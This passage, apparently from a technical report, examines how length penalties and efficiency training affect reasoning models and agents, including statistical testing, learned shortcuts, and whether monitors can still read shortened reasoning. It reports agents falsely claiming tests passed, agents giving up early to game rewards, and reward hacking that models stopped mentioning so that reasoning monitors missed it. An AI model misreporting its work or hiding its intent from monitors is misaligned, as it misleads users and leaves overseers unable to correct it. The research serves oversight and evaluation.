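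Moonshot then combined the nine experts into one model by on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer to a task at a given effort level, and the expert for that kind of task and level is its teacher. If the teacher gives the next word a probability of 60% and the student only 30%, training raises the student's probability. According to a summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot limits the training signal to keep it from varying too much.

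Because the experts train separately, a strong penalty at low effort can't shorten the reasoning of a max-effort expert. The method requires nine sets of reinforcement learning and a final stage that has to keep the levels distinct within one model. Kimi (2026) launched K3 in July with only max effort and promised the other levels later. SemiAnalysis now lists all three, with max as the default and no option to turn thinking off.

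DeepSeek trains its levels together. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the prompt states an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty depends on it:

penalty = the smaller of C and k(b) × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − lowest level) ÷ τ)

Here b is the effort level, C is the largest possible penalty, k₀ sets the penalty's overall strength, and τ controls how fast the penalty weakens as effort rises. The penalty grows linearly with the number of tokens until it reaches C. DeepSeek uses it for both single answers and multi-step agent tasks.

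The next table uses invented settings: a lowest level of 25, τ of 25, k₀ of 0.2, a reference length of 10,000 tokens and C of 0.5.

| Effort level | Penalty for 5,000 tokens | Penalty for 20,000 tokens | Penalty for 60,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 75 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

At level 25, cutting a correct answer from 20,000 tokens to 5,000 adds 0.30 to its reward, but at level 100 it adds only 0.015. Because of the upper limit, a correct answer with a basic reward of 1 never scores below 0.5 with these settings, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), on training small models to call outside help, warns that a very large cost penalty can discourage successful rollouts that use tools.

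Training compares each response only with others at the same effort level and subtracts their mean reward. It is essential to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing would make the effort levels hardly differ on problems that the model always solves.

The formula has two weaknesses for agents. First, it also penalizes length in failed attempts. If two attempts at effort level 25 fail after 5,000 and 20,000 tokens, the shorter gets an advantage of +0.15 and the longer −0.15. At level 100, the difference is negligible, so any habit of giving up early should appear mostly at low effort. Multiplying the penalty by the share of correct attempts, as Boss Zhipin's researchers do, would remove the incentive to give up early when every attempt fails. Second, the formula counts only reasoning tokens, so an agent can lower its penalty by thinking less at each step even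 if it then takes more steps and uses more compute overall.

DeepSeek also had to correct for its scheduling software, which can unintentionally bias a model towards short answers whatever the reward. The system generates rollouts continuously and trains on them as they finish, so the short ones arrive first and fill the early batches. To keep the model from overfitting to these, DeepSeek's engineers limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once, and can discard short ones that return early.

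In DeepSeek's public service, low, high and max effort correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100. Levels between those used in training also work. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* guide, levels 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy of level 100 while using well under half the tokens.

The model can benefit from a large budget. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, it succeeded in 57 of 84 episodes at max effort with up to 393,216 tokens per call, and in 32 at its default effort with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The effort level and the cap changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but a model with severe length overfitting would be unlikely to have gained so much.

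More reasoning effort doesn't always lead to more solved tasks. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-building tasks. The model solved 7 at low effort, using an average of about 38,000 reasoning tokens, 19 at high effort, using about 138,000, and 18 at max effort, using about 189,000.

A higher effort setting can also lead an agent to replace some of its exploration with extra reasoning. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five out of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 59.9 to 56.1. On 28 tasks that required the agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, K3.1 Pro passed 52% of runs at its default effort and 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more text at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the shared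 workspace where the problem lay.

### Self-distillation and the loss of long reasoning

A model can lose the benefit of long reasoning even without a length penalty. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, July 2026) studies a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The student copy attempts a problem. The teacher copy has the worked solution in its prompt and scores each word the student writes. The method is attractive because it doesn't need a larger model.

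They trained five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with each attempt limited to 4,096 tokens, then tested them on three mathematics competitions with a limit of 38,912 tokens. All five became less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 61.2% to 60.4% for OLMo-7B, the least affected.

The drop in performance depended on the token budget. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the three models tested at several budgets matched or outperformed the original models. With 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did no better than the originals, often did worse, and gave much shorter answers. Self-distillation had removed the gains these models usually get from thinking for longer.

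A comparison using Qwen3-1.7B shows that the short training attempts, though an obvious possible cause, can't be the whole explanation. Every trained version below had the same 4,096-token limit.

| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2% |
| The model itself, with the solution | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |

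The larger teacher helped when it was given only the problem, but did harm when it was also given the solution. A teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to points where the reasoning could go several ways. A teacher that already has the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". The student learns to avoid these words, although it doesn't have the solution and may need to reconsider. They are much the same words that Liu and colleagues preserved by relaxing the clipping rule. With the full solution, the teacher also had fewer points along the student's attempts where the reasoning could branch, and their median share fell from about 8.3% of positions to 3.5%.

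The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational, but one experiment also supports it. After Qwen3-4B was trained on attempts written with its thinking turned off, its average accuracy with thinking on barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%. The damage seems to occur only when the teacher corrects the long reasoning itself.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both finish training with distillation, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned from more than 40 teachers. Their developers describe teachers with different skills or effort levels. This is closer to distillation from the larger teacher that saw only the problem, which left Qwen3-1.7B's answers about as long as before. If a developer gives the teacher the solutions to avoid the cost of a larger model, the student could lose the long reasoning that the high-effort setting is supposed to provide.

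## Testing for lost ability and learned shortcuts

Training for efficiency can damage an agent in two ways. The agent may lose an ability and fail a hard task even with plenty of time and tokens. Or it may keep the ability but learn a shortcut, such as skipping a check, to finish sooner. The average success rate is a weak test for both, because small losses are hard to measure and some shortcuts don't lower the score.

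### A three-point drop on 200 tasks

Suppose an agent solves 120 of 200 test tasks before training (60%) and 114 after it (57%). If the two versions attempted separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the change is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 200) = 0.049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured change, from about −13 to +7 points. It includes zero, so the measured loss is not statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 12 points, which would be a fifth of the agent's original successes. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that a difference may be non-significant because there is no real difference or because the test was too small to detect a loss.

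Running both versions on the same tasks narrows the interval, because some tasks are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference task by task. Suppose both versions solve 106 tasks, only the old one solves another 14, and only the new one solves 8. The difference is −1 on 14 tasks, +1 on 8 and 0 on the other 178. The standard error falls to 0.023 and the interval to between −7.6 and +1.6 points.

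The benefit is smaller when an agent's results vary a lot between attempts at the same task. If only the old version solved 35 of the tasks and only the new one solved 29, the interval would run from −10.8 to +4.8. Repeating each task reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Agents under a hard cap may need more attempts. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that token caps in program-repair tests raised the variance of results on a task to about 1.5 times the uncapped level.

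Testers should also decide, before they see any results, how large a loss they would accept. With a limit of 5 points, the new agent passes only if the whole interval lies above −5. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The agent in the paired example fails because its interval reaches −7.6. If the two versions had solved the same number of tasks and still disagreed on 22, the interval would have been ±4.6 and the agent would have passed. If the measured drop stayed at 3 points, showing that the loss was below 5 would take about 1,050 tasks if both versions attempted the same ones, or about 4,700 tasks per version if they were tested on separate sets.

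Krishnamachari advises basing the limit on a practical need rather than choosing a round number. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed compressed models to lose 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model passed clearly, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed. Savings also need to be tested. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calls a method more efficient only if its results pass the non-inferiority test and the whole paired interval for at least one resource shows a reduction.

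A confidence interval can be too narrow if it treats related tasks as independent. Results on tasks from the same code repository tend to be correlated, so 200 tasks from ten repositories provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. The interval also describes only one trained model. Another training run with the same reward could produce a better or worse model, so several runs are needed to support a claim about the reward.

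### Comparisons that the average leaves out

The same three-point drop could conceal a much larger loss on hard tasks.

| Tasks | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 routine | 100 (67%) | 106 (71%) |
| 50 hard | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| All 200 | 120 (60%) | 114 (57%) |

Testers have to choose the hard tasks in advance, for instance by how long people take to complete them. If they instead pick the tasks that the original agent has just failed, its score on them is zero by definition, and the trained agent cannot score lower.

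A second test should give the agent a much larger budget than it had in training, since length overfitting appears only at larger budgets. A third should use an unfamiliar environment, where shortcuts learned in training may fail. For example, an agent that has learned which drawer usually holds the keys can skip the others, but this stops working when someone rearranges the house.

The last comparison is with a control agent trained for just as long on the same tasks without the length penalty. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's habits even without such a penalty. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the source of the tasks. One agent came to use more tool calls, while the other used fewer, wrote shorter records and, in one example, no longer corrected itself. If a developer had added a length penalty to the second run and compared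 the agent only before and after training, they would probably have blamed the penalty for these changes.

Lamb and colleagues made most of these comparisons, but their main results measure success, compliance and spending, not skipped checks or false reports of success.

*CRISP* (2026) trained search agents with a reward for efficiency and tested whether they had stopped exploring. It removed that reward, then trained both these agents and ordinary ones for longer on correctness alone. The efficient agents still had shorter rollouts and varied their actions more than the ordinary agents, with about the same accuracy. They also failed less often to produce a valid answer, but this measure doesn't count valid answers that are wrong as failures, so an agent that gave up and guessed would have passed.

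### Side effects of a length penalty in small models

Early in 2026, two researchers spent two weeks looking for side effects of a length penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which lowers a correct answer's score when it is long relative to other correct answers. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation. The researchers trained a control model for 100 updates with the penalty set to zero. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had released.

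The strongest penalty cut Qwen's output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 seemed to hold, but each saved model attempted each of the 30 problems only once. At an accuracy near 65%, each score has a margin of error of about 17 points, so this check could rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate loss.

Shortcuts appeared outside mathematics. The researchers gave Qwen a 2,500-token text with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After training with a penalty of 0.4, it was right in 84%, a drop of 10 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 19). In half of its wrong attempts, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. The researchers compared the trained model with the original model rather than the control, so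 the mathematics training itself may have contributed to the drop.

When told to think step by step, the trained model went back to checking word by word. This suggests that it could still do the careful checking but no longer did so by default. Testers can try the same thing with other agents, because an instruction to work through every step should help an agent that has learned a shortcut but do little for one that has lost the ability.

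In another test, the model had to move one method out of a Python class and return all the code. The penalised model's success fell sharply on two of these tasks. It wrote the new function correctly but often stopped copying the class at the point where the old method had been. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method also needed a change, performance recovered fully. They concluded that the model skipped some copying but still made every important change. This reading is generous, because anyone who replaced the old file with this output would lose working code. The penalised model had also trained for 160 updates, compared with only 100 for the control.

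On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, all three models also refused bluntly more often than their controls, by roughly 3 to 8 points, and explained their refusals less often. Their compliance rates changed little, and in no consistent direction. A language model compared the answers to 100 ordinary chat requests and found no clear difference in hallucination, confusion, tone or amount of information.

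The researchers disagree with Arora and Zanette about whether shorter reasoning is less honest. Both studies used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found them less often in the penalised models. In the later study, the researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer, and found that it did so more often as reasoning got shorter.

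The two results are compatible. A model that writes "the professor says B, but I should work it out myself" and then picks B passes the keyword search but fails the stricter test. When the researchers put the hint in its original place in the prompt and used the keyword search on Arora and Zanette's models, they reproduced the original figures at all but one setting. Penalised models therefore seem to mention hints less, but are more open about relying on them when they do. The researchers could not explain the rise, and estimated that about 59% of it remained under the strongest penalty after allowing for the shorter answers.

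Overall, they found no critically bad side effect, which is a fair summary for small models answering single questions. Their penalty applied only to correct answers, so it did not encourage the models to give up. None of the tests involved an agent whose actions had consequences.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found more worrying changes in models trained with L1, the method that teaches a model to follow a requested length. Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the interval for the change is about −17 to −3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The share of harmful agent tasks the model completed also rose, from 55.5% to 61.7%, but the 176 tasks were built from only 44 basic ones, so that rise could easily be chance.

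After L1 training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model admitted that a question had no answer in the text provided 34.6% of the time, down from 51.0%, and its average output on these questions shrank by almost two thirds. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on the same test. Zeng and colleagues compared each model with its untrained original, so they can't separate the effect of the length reward from that of the rest of the training. Adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's prompt, with no training, also lowered its share of safe responses, to 63.0%. But its average output on the safety test grew from 682 tokens to 880, so shorter output can't explain the drop.

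### How shortcuts show in an agent's record

An agent can hide a skipped check by reporting that its work is done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with an imitation of its host program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try.

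Agents that fail often report success. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of video games without being able to run the games. Of 617 unsuccessful attempts, agents submitted the work as complete in 70%, and in at least 31% they reported that their checks had passed or that they had verified the work. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine completion reports that the record contradicted. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial or total failure.

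Counting tests would not expose the problem, because *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that neither running a repository's test suite nor passing the last test run was associated with fewer of the faulty submissions it calls silent misses. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a better criterion, under which a claim of verification is supported only if a relevant check followed the last change to the code. By this standard, 22 of 510 rollouts contained an unsupported claim in one version of its system, compared with 32 of 510 in another. This difference may be due to chance.

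All of these figures describe agents in general. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted unsupported claims of success before and after training an agent for efficiency, and *Knowing When to Stop* did not test any training. This measurement is now practical. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% when it was only asked to look for unfaithful claims.

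The closest evidence about skipped testing is mildly reassuring. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut the median number of steps by 35% on one benchmark and 24% on another. A comparison of records listed overly narrow testing as a fault of the model before training. But the comparison concentrated on tasks the model had learned to solve during training, and harmful shortcuts would be easier to find among tasks it had begun to fail.

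Another sign of a shortcut is that an agent checks less before taking an action it can't undo. It might delete files without listing them, or pay an invoice without opening it. A tester could mark every irreversible action in the records and count how often the agent had read the relevant information since that information last changed. No experiment on efficiency training appears to have done this either.

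*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) offers methods that these tests could use. It trained two agents that differed only in whether they received a small penalty, worth a fortieth of the reward for success. It then counted each agent's repeated observations, returns to the same place and actions that revealed something new. The penalised agent repeated itself less and explored more, so a penalty does not have to make an agent less observant. However, these counts measure exploration in general and would not necessarily reveal a specific mistake, such as deleting the wrong file.

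The third sign is giving up early, which agents can have an incentive to do whenever failing with little effort scores better than trying. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), most early submissions scored close to zero, so submitting nothing was no worse than trying. Agents submitted nothing more and more often over the first twenty training steps, until the designers penalized it by 1.5. In one run, *ASTRA* (2026), a training method unrelated to the test set of that name, rewarded agents only for avoiding wrong or irrelevant tool calls, and the number of turns soon dropped sharply.

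Surrender can also make a rollout longer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an unfinished attempt 0. In a group with two wrong answers and two unfinished attempts, the mean is −0.5, so the unfinished attempts get an advantage of +0.5. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) found that penalising wrong answers under a hard budget led to more attempts that hit the limit, longer rollouts and fewer correct answers. Testers who looked only for short failures would miss these longer ones.

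Xia and colleagues still provide the clearest measurement of models giving up after efficiency training, but they studied single answers. For an agent, a tester could restore the environment to the point where the agent stopped, make it continue, and measure how often it then succeeds. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents trained to save steps.

### Telling a shortcut from a saving

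Some checks are unnecessary. In one record from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a test file once, but the agent ran it twice, and all 38 tests passed both times. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running a check only once for each state of the code, since repeating it on unchanged code rarely reveals anything. An agent that learns to skip the second run is therefore justified in doing so.

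In another record from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents*, the agent submitted its work with the message "All tests passed successfully", although the required check had not run. This shortcut is harmful because the agent skipped the only step that could have revealed a fault, and the user, told that all tests had passed, had no reason to run it.

Many cases are harder to judge because skipping the same step can be safe on one set of tasks and harmful on another. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) studied a team of models in which a verifier reviews code before submission. On 100 programming tasks, skipping the verifier under certain conditions saved 16% of the tokens, and the pass rate went from 69% to 70%. On another 100 tasks, skipping it let errors through. Running the code as a safeguard restored the full pass rate and reduced the saving to 13%.

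A check that finds nothing also looks wasteful in hindsight. *JET* (2026) makes an agent answer a question about a code repository after every step, finds the earliest step at which its answers are best, and trains it to stop there. This works well for gathering information, where the agent either has what it needs or doesn't. A final test, however, matters only when it finds a fault. If it catches a serious fault in one task out of 20, skipping it lowers the success rate by 5 points, even though it changes nothing in the other 19 tasks. A penalty of more than 0.05 for running the test would then teach the agent to skip it, and a comparison on 200 shared tasks would barely detect the loss.

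One cautious rule is to skip checks only where a mistake would do little harm. *As Expected?* (2026) has an agent predict the result of each action, except those that only look something up, and replan when the observation doesn't match. Testers can also plant faults, such as a changed file or a wrong account number, and compare how often the penalised agent and its control notice them. Because every task then contains a fault to find, testers need far fewer tasks to tell whether the agent has stopped checking.

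## Testing whether monitors can still read the shortened reasoning

An agent's actions don't always show why it took them. Suppose a coding agent edits a failing test so that it passes. It could be correcting an outdated test or avoiding fixing a bug. If the agent has written "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test", a reader knows which it was. Developers therefore use monitors, usually other language models, to read an agent's reasoning and look for signs of trouble.

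Reading agents' reasoning can reveal behaviour that test scores would not. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents. METR found that some agents recruited others into risky experiments and that one considered sacrificing its own success for the group.

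Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what drove the model's behaviour. Training that shortens the reasoning can reduce monitorability without lowering the success rate.

### How a useful sentence disappears

A model rewarded only for correct answers and short text gets no credit for explaining itself. Suppose a question comes with a correct hint, and the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. The attempts are identical except that two include a 20-token sentence admitting that the model relied on the hint. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, that sentence lowers the reward by 0.002. GRPO then divides each attempt's difference from the mean reward by the standard deviation, which is 0.001 here, so the attempts with the sentence get an advantage of −1 and those without it get +1. The gap in advantage between failure and success in the desk-lamp errand was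 just as large.

Real attempts differ in many other ways, so the pressure to cut any one sentence is weaker. Still, a sentence that helps only the monitor is among the easiest to cut without losing task success.

Puduppully and colleagues show that a model can give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. They used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, a model should add the glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, it gets the same total by an invalid step.

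Their small models learned only from valid solutions, and nothing in the training rewarded them for hiding anything. Yet on the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

Other models learned from problems paired with solutions to different problems. On problems of the lengths used in training, they still answered 82% correctly, although none of their written solutions was valid. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would have scored about 15% on these longer problems. The models could evidently do short calculations without useful text, but not long ones. An agent may likewise need no written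 reasoning for easy steps, so its success rate can stay high after it stops explaining them.

### When brevity conflicts with readable reasoning

In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict which rewards make reasoning harder to monitor. They separate the reward for the output from any reward for the reasoning text, and ask whether the same text can earn both and still describe the model's work.

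| Relation between the rewards | Example of a reward on the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A bonus for sound steps, which also lead to better answers | Improves |
| Orthogonal | A bonus for writing in capital letters, which leaves the model free to describe its work | Stays the same |
| In conflict | A penalty for mentioning a shortcut that the output reward favours | Falls |

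A length penalty can be orthogonal to the reward for the final output or in conflict with it, depending on how much the model has to write. In one of Kaufmann and colleagues' tasks, a model tracks a coin through a series of flips and reports which side ends up on top. For each flip, it can write "the coin shows heads, then someone turns it over, so it shows tails". Under a severe length penalty, it has to use abbreviations, and a reader can no longer be sure that the abbreviations refer to a coin.

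Suppose a clear account of 20 coin flips takes at least 100 tokens. A penalty that starts at 300 tokens is orthogonal to the output reward, because the model can write the clear account without being penalized. If the penalty starts at 30 tokens, it conflicts with the output reward, because the model can't track the coin in readable text and also avoid the penalty. A length penalty therefore becomes a problem when avoiding it requires text shorter than the shortest readable account of the necessary work.

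Kaufmann and colleagues trained models on the coin task and on a task where the model plants a backdoor, or hidden weakness, in code. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classified as conflicting and stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also harder to train with, apparently because models tend to reason readably unless strongly pressured not to. These were toy tasks, but the results suggest that easing a length penalty on hard problems could protect readability as well as accuracy.

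Shortened reasoning may still contain the information a monitor needs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes the information in the text from the monitor's ability to extract it. A monitor that has learned the model's abbreviations might recover the state of a coin, for example, but could not recover a hint that the model never mentioned.

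The three-way classification doesn't handle unmentioned hints well. It deals mainly with work that the model has to do in writing, but a hint can influence an answer without any written work. The model can admit to using the hint in one sentence, which fits within almost any token budget, so the length penalty should count as orthogonal. The model may still drop that sentence, because the reward doesn't require it.

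### What three length rewards did to planted influences

The hint experiments by Arora and Zanette and in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* tested only one form of length penalty. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three rewards: a hard cap, L1's requested length, and a group penalty that favours correct answers shorter than the others in their group.

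They then planted cues, meaning information that could influence the answer, in two kinds of questions outside mathematics. Some questions asked for help with a decision and included information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Others were medical questions with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A monitor read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

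Scoring the monitor is difficult because a model might have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it does so in 20 of 100 attempts without the cue and 60 of 100 with it. The cue then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 answers, or 67%. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, or 50%, it gets a detection score of 0.50 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75. The full score also takes false alarms into account:

monitorability = detection score × √(share correctly left unflagged without the cue × share correctly left unflagged with it)

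The second share covers only attempts in which the model saw the cue but didn't give the suggested answer. If both shares are 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or nothing.

The shortened reasoning remained mostly monitorable. On the questions about users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning still tended to open with a summary of the user's profile and relate the answer to it.

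On the medical questions, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But the scores of all three L1 models fell by more than 0.2 when they had a budget of 512 tokens, and Qwen3-4B's went from 0.87 to 0.62. That model was also easier to mislead. The claim about colleagues raised its chance of giving the wrong answer by 31 percentage points, compared with 21 before training.

The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue as agreeing with its own medical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A length penalty does not obviously explain this second change, since "my colleagues agree with me" is about as long as "I am following my colleagues".

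How much a model's reasoning had shrunk predicted the loss of readability better than its final length did. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a hard cap, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore can't set one minimum length for every model and assume that any longer reasoning is readable.

The L1 results also allow a comparison within one model, because the three budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens were different requests to the same trained weights. With 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B wrote almost as much as the original model and lost little monitorability, so the training had not destroyed its ability to acknowledge the cue. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared trained models with their originals, not with controls trained on the same problems without a length reward. Their results therefore can't fully separate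 the effect of the length reward from that of training on mathematics.

### Reasoning that no longer predicts the model's choices

An overseer may also want to know how the model will decide the next case. To measure this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues had other models predict its answer to a similar question, first without its reasoning on the original question and then with it. The gain from reading the reasoning is

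gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. The gain is 38%, because accuracy rose by 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points. The table also gives consistency, the share of ten answers to the same question that match the most common one.

| Model and training | Gain from reading the reasoning | Consistency |
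|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, original | 38.4% | 91.9% |
| Hard cap | 38.5% | 91.5% |
| Group penalty | 29.7% | 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 21.5% | 84.7% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 20.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| Hard cap | 29.6% | 91.3% |
| Group penalty | 33.1% | 90.9% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 89.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 87.8% |

The gain from reading the reasoning fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, reward and budget. Much of the loss came from inconsistent answers, which no explanation could have made predictable. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose, but it diagnosed diabetes in about a quarter of attempts for patients with normal levels.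 Across the diabetes cases, the gain fell from 77% to 12%.

The two L1 rows for Olmo3-7B show that a larger budget did not undo this damage. Longer text may let a monitor spot an outside influence again, but it can't make an erratic model predictable. Shorter reasoning doesn't always cause this damage, since the group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and slightly raised the gain.

None of these tests involved long agent tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that hides a harmful side task inside an agent's main task, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough. Agents that write little at each step, as Lamb and colleagues' did, may also have less padding to cut before a length penalty removes important reasoning.

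### Penalising what the model writes

A length penalty reduces a model's reward by the same amount for an admission of cheating as for any other sentence of that length, whereas a content penalty reduces it for the admission itself. Under a content penalty, a model can therefore get more reward by cheating without admitting it than by cheating openly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions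 rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the training was working.

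In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, concludes more generally that too much training pressure on an agent's reasoning can teach the agent to hide its intent while still cheating, so developers may have to accept some loss of performance to keep the reasoning useful for oversight.

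Penalising length is safer than this, but a poorly chosen measure of length can still distort the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but some models learned to reward hack by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted long passages as only a few words.

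### Longer reasoning can be harder to read

Shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster to oversee. At $3 per million input tokens, running a monitor on 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs 3 cents, compared with 0.9 cents for 3,000 tokens. Over a million rollouts, that is $30,000 versus $9,000. The difference matters even more for people, who might need half an hour to read the longer text and less than ten minutes to read the shorter one.

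Long text can also make the important sentence hard to find or make the reasoning look more careful than it is. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three limits on response length. They scored monitorability as the share of hint-driven answers the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly did not flag.

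| Limit in training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
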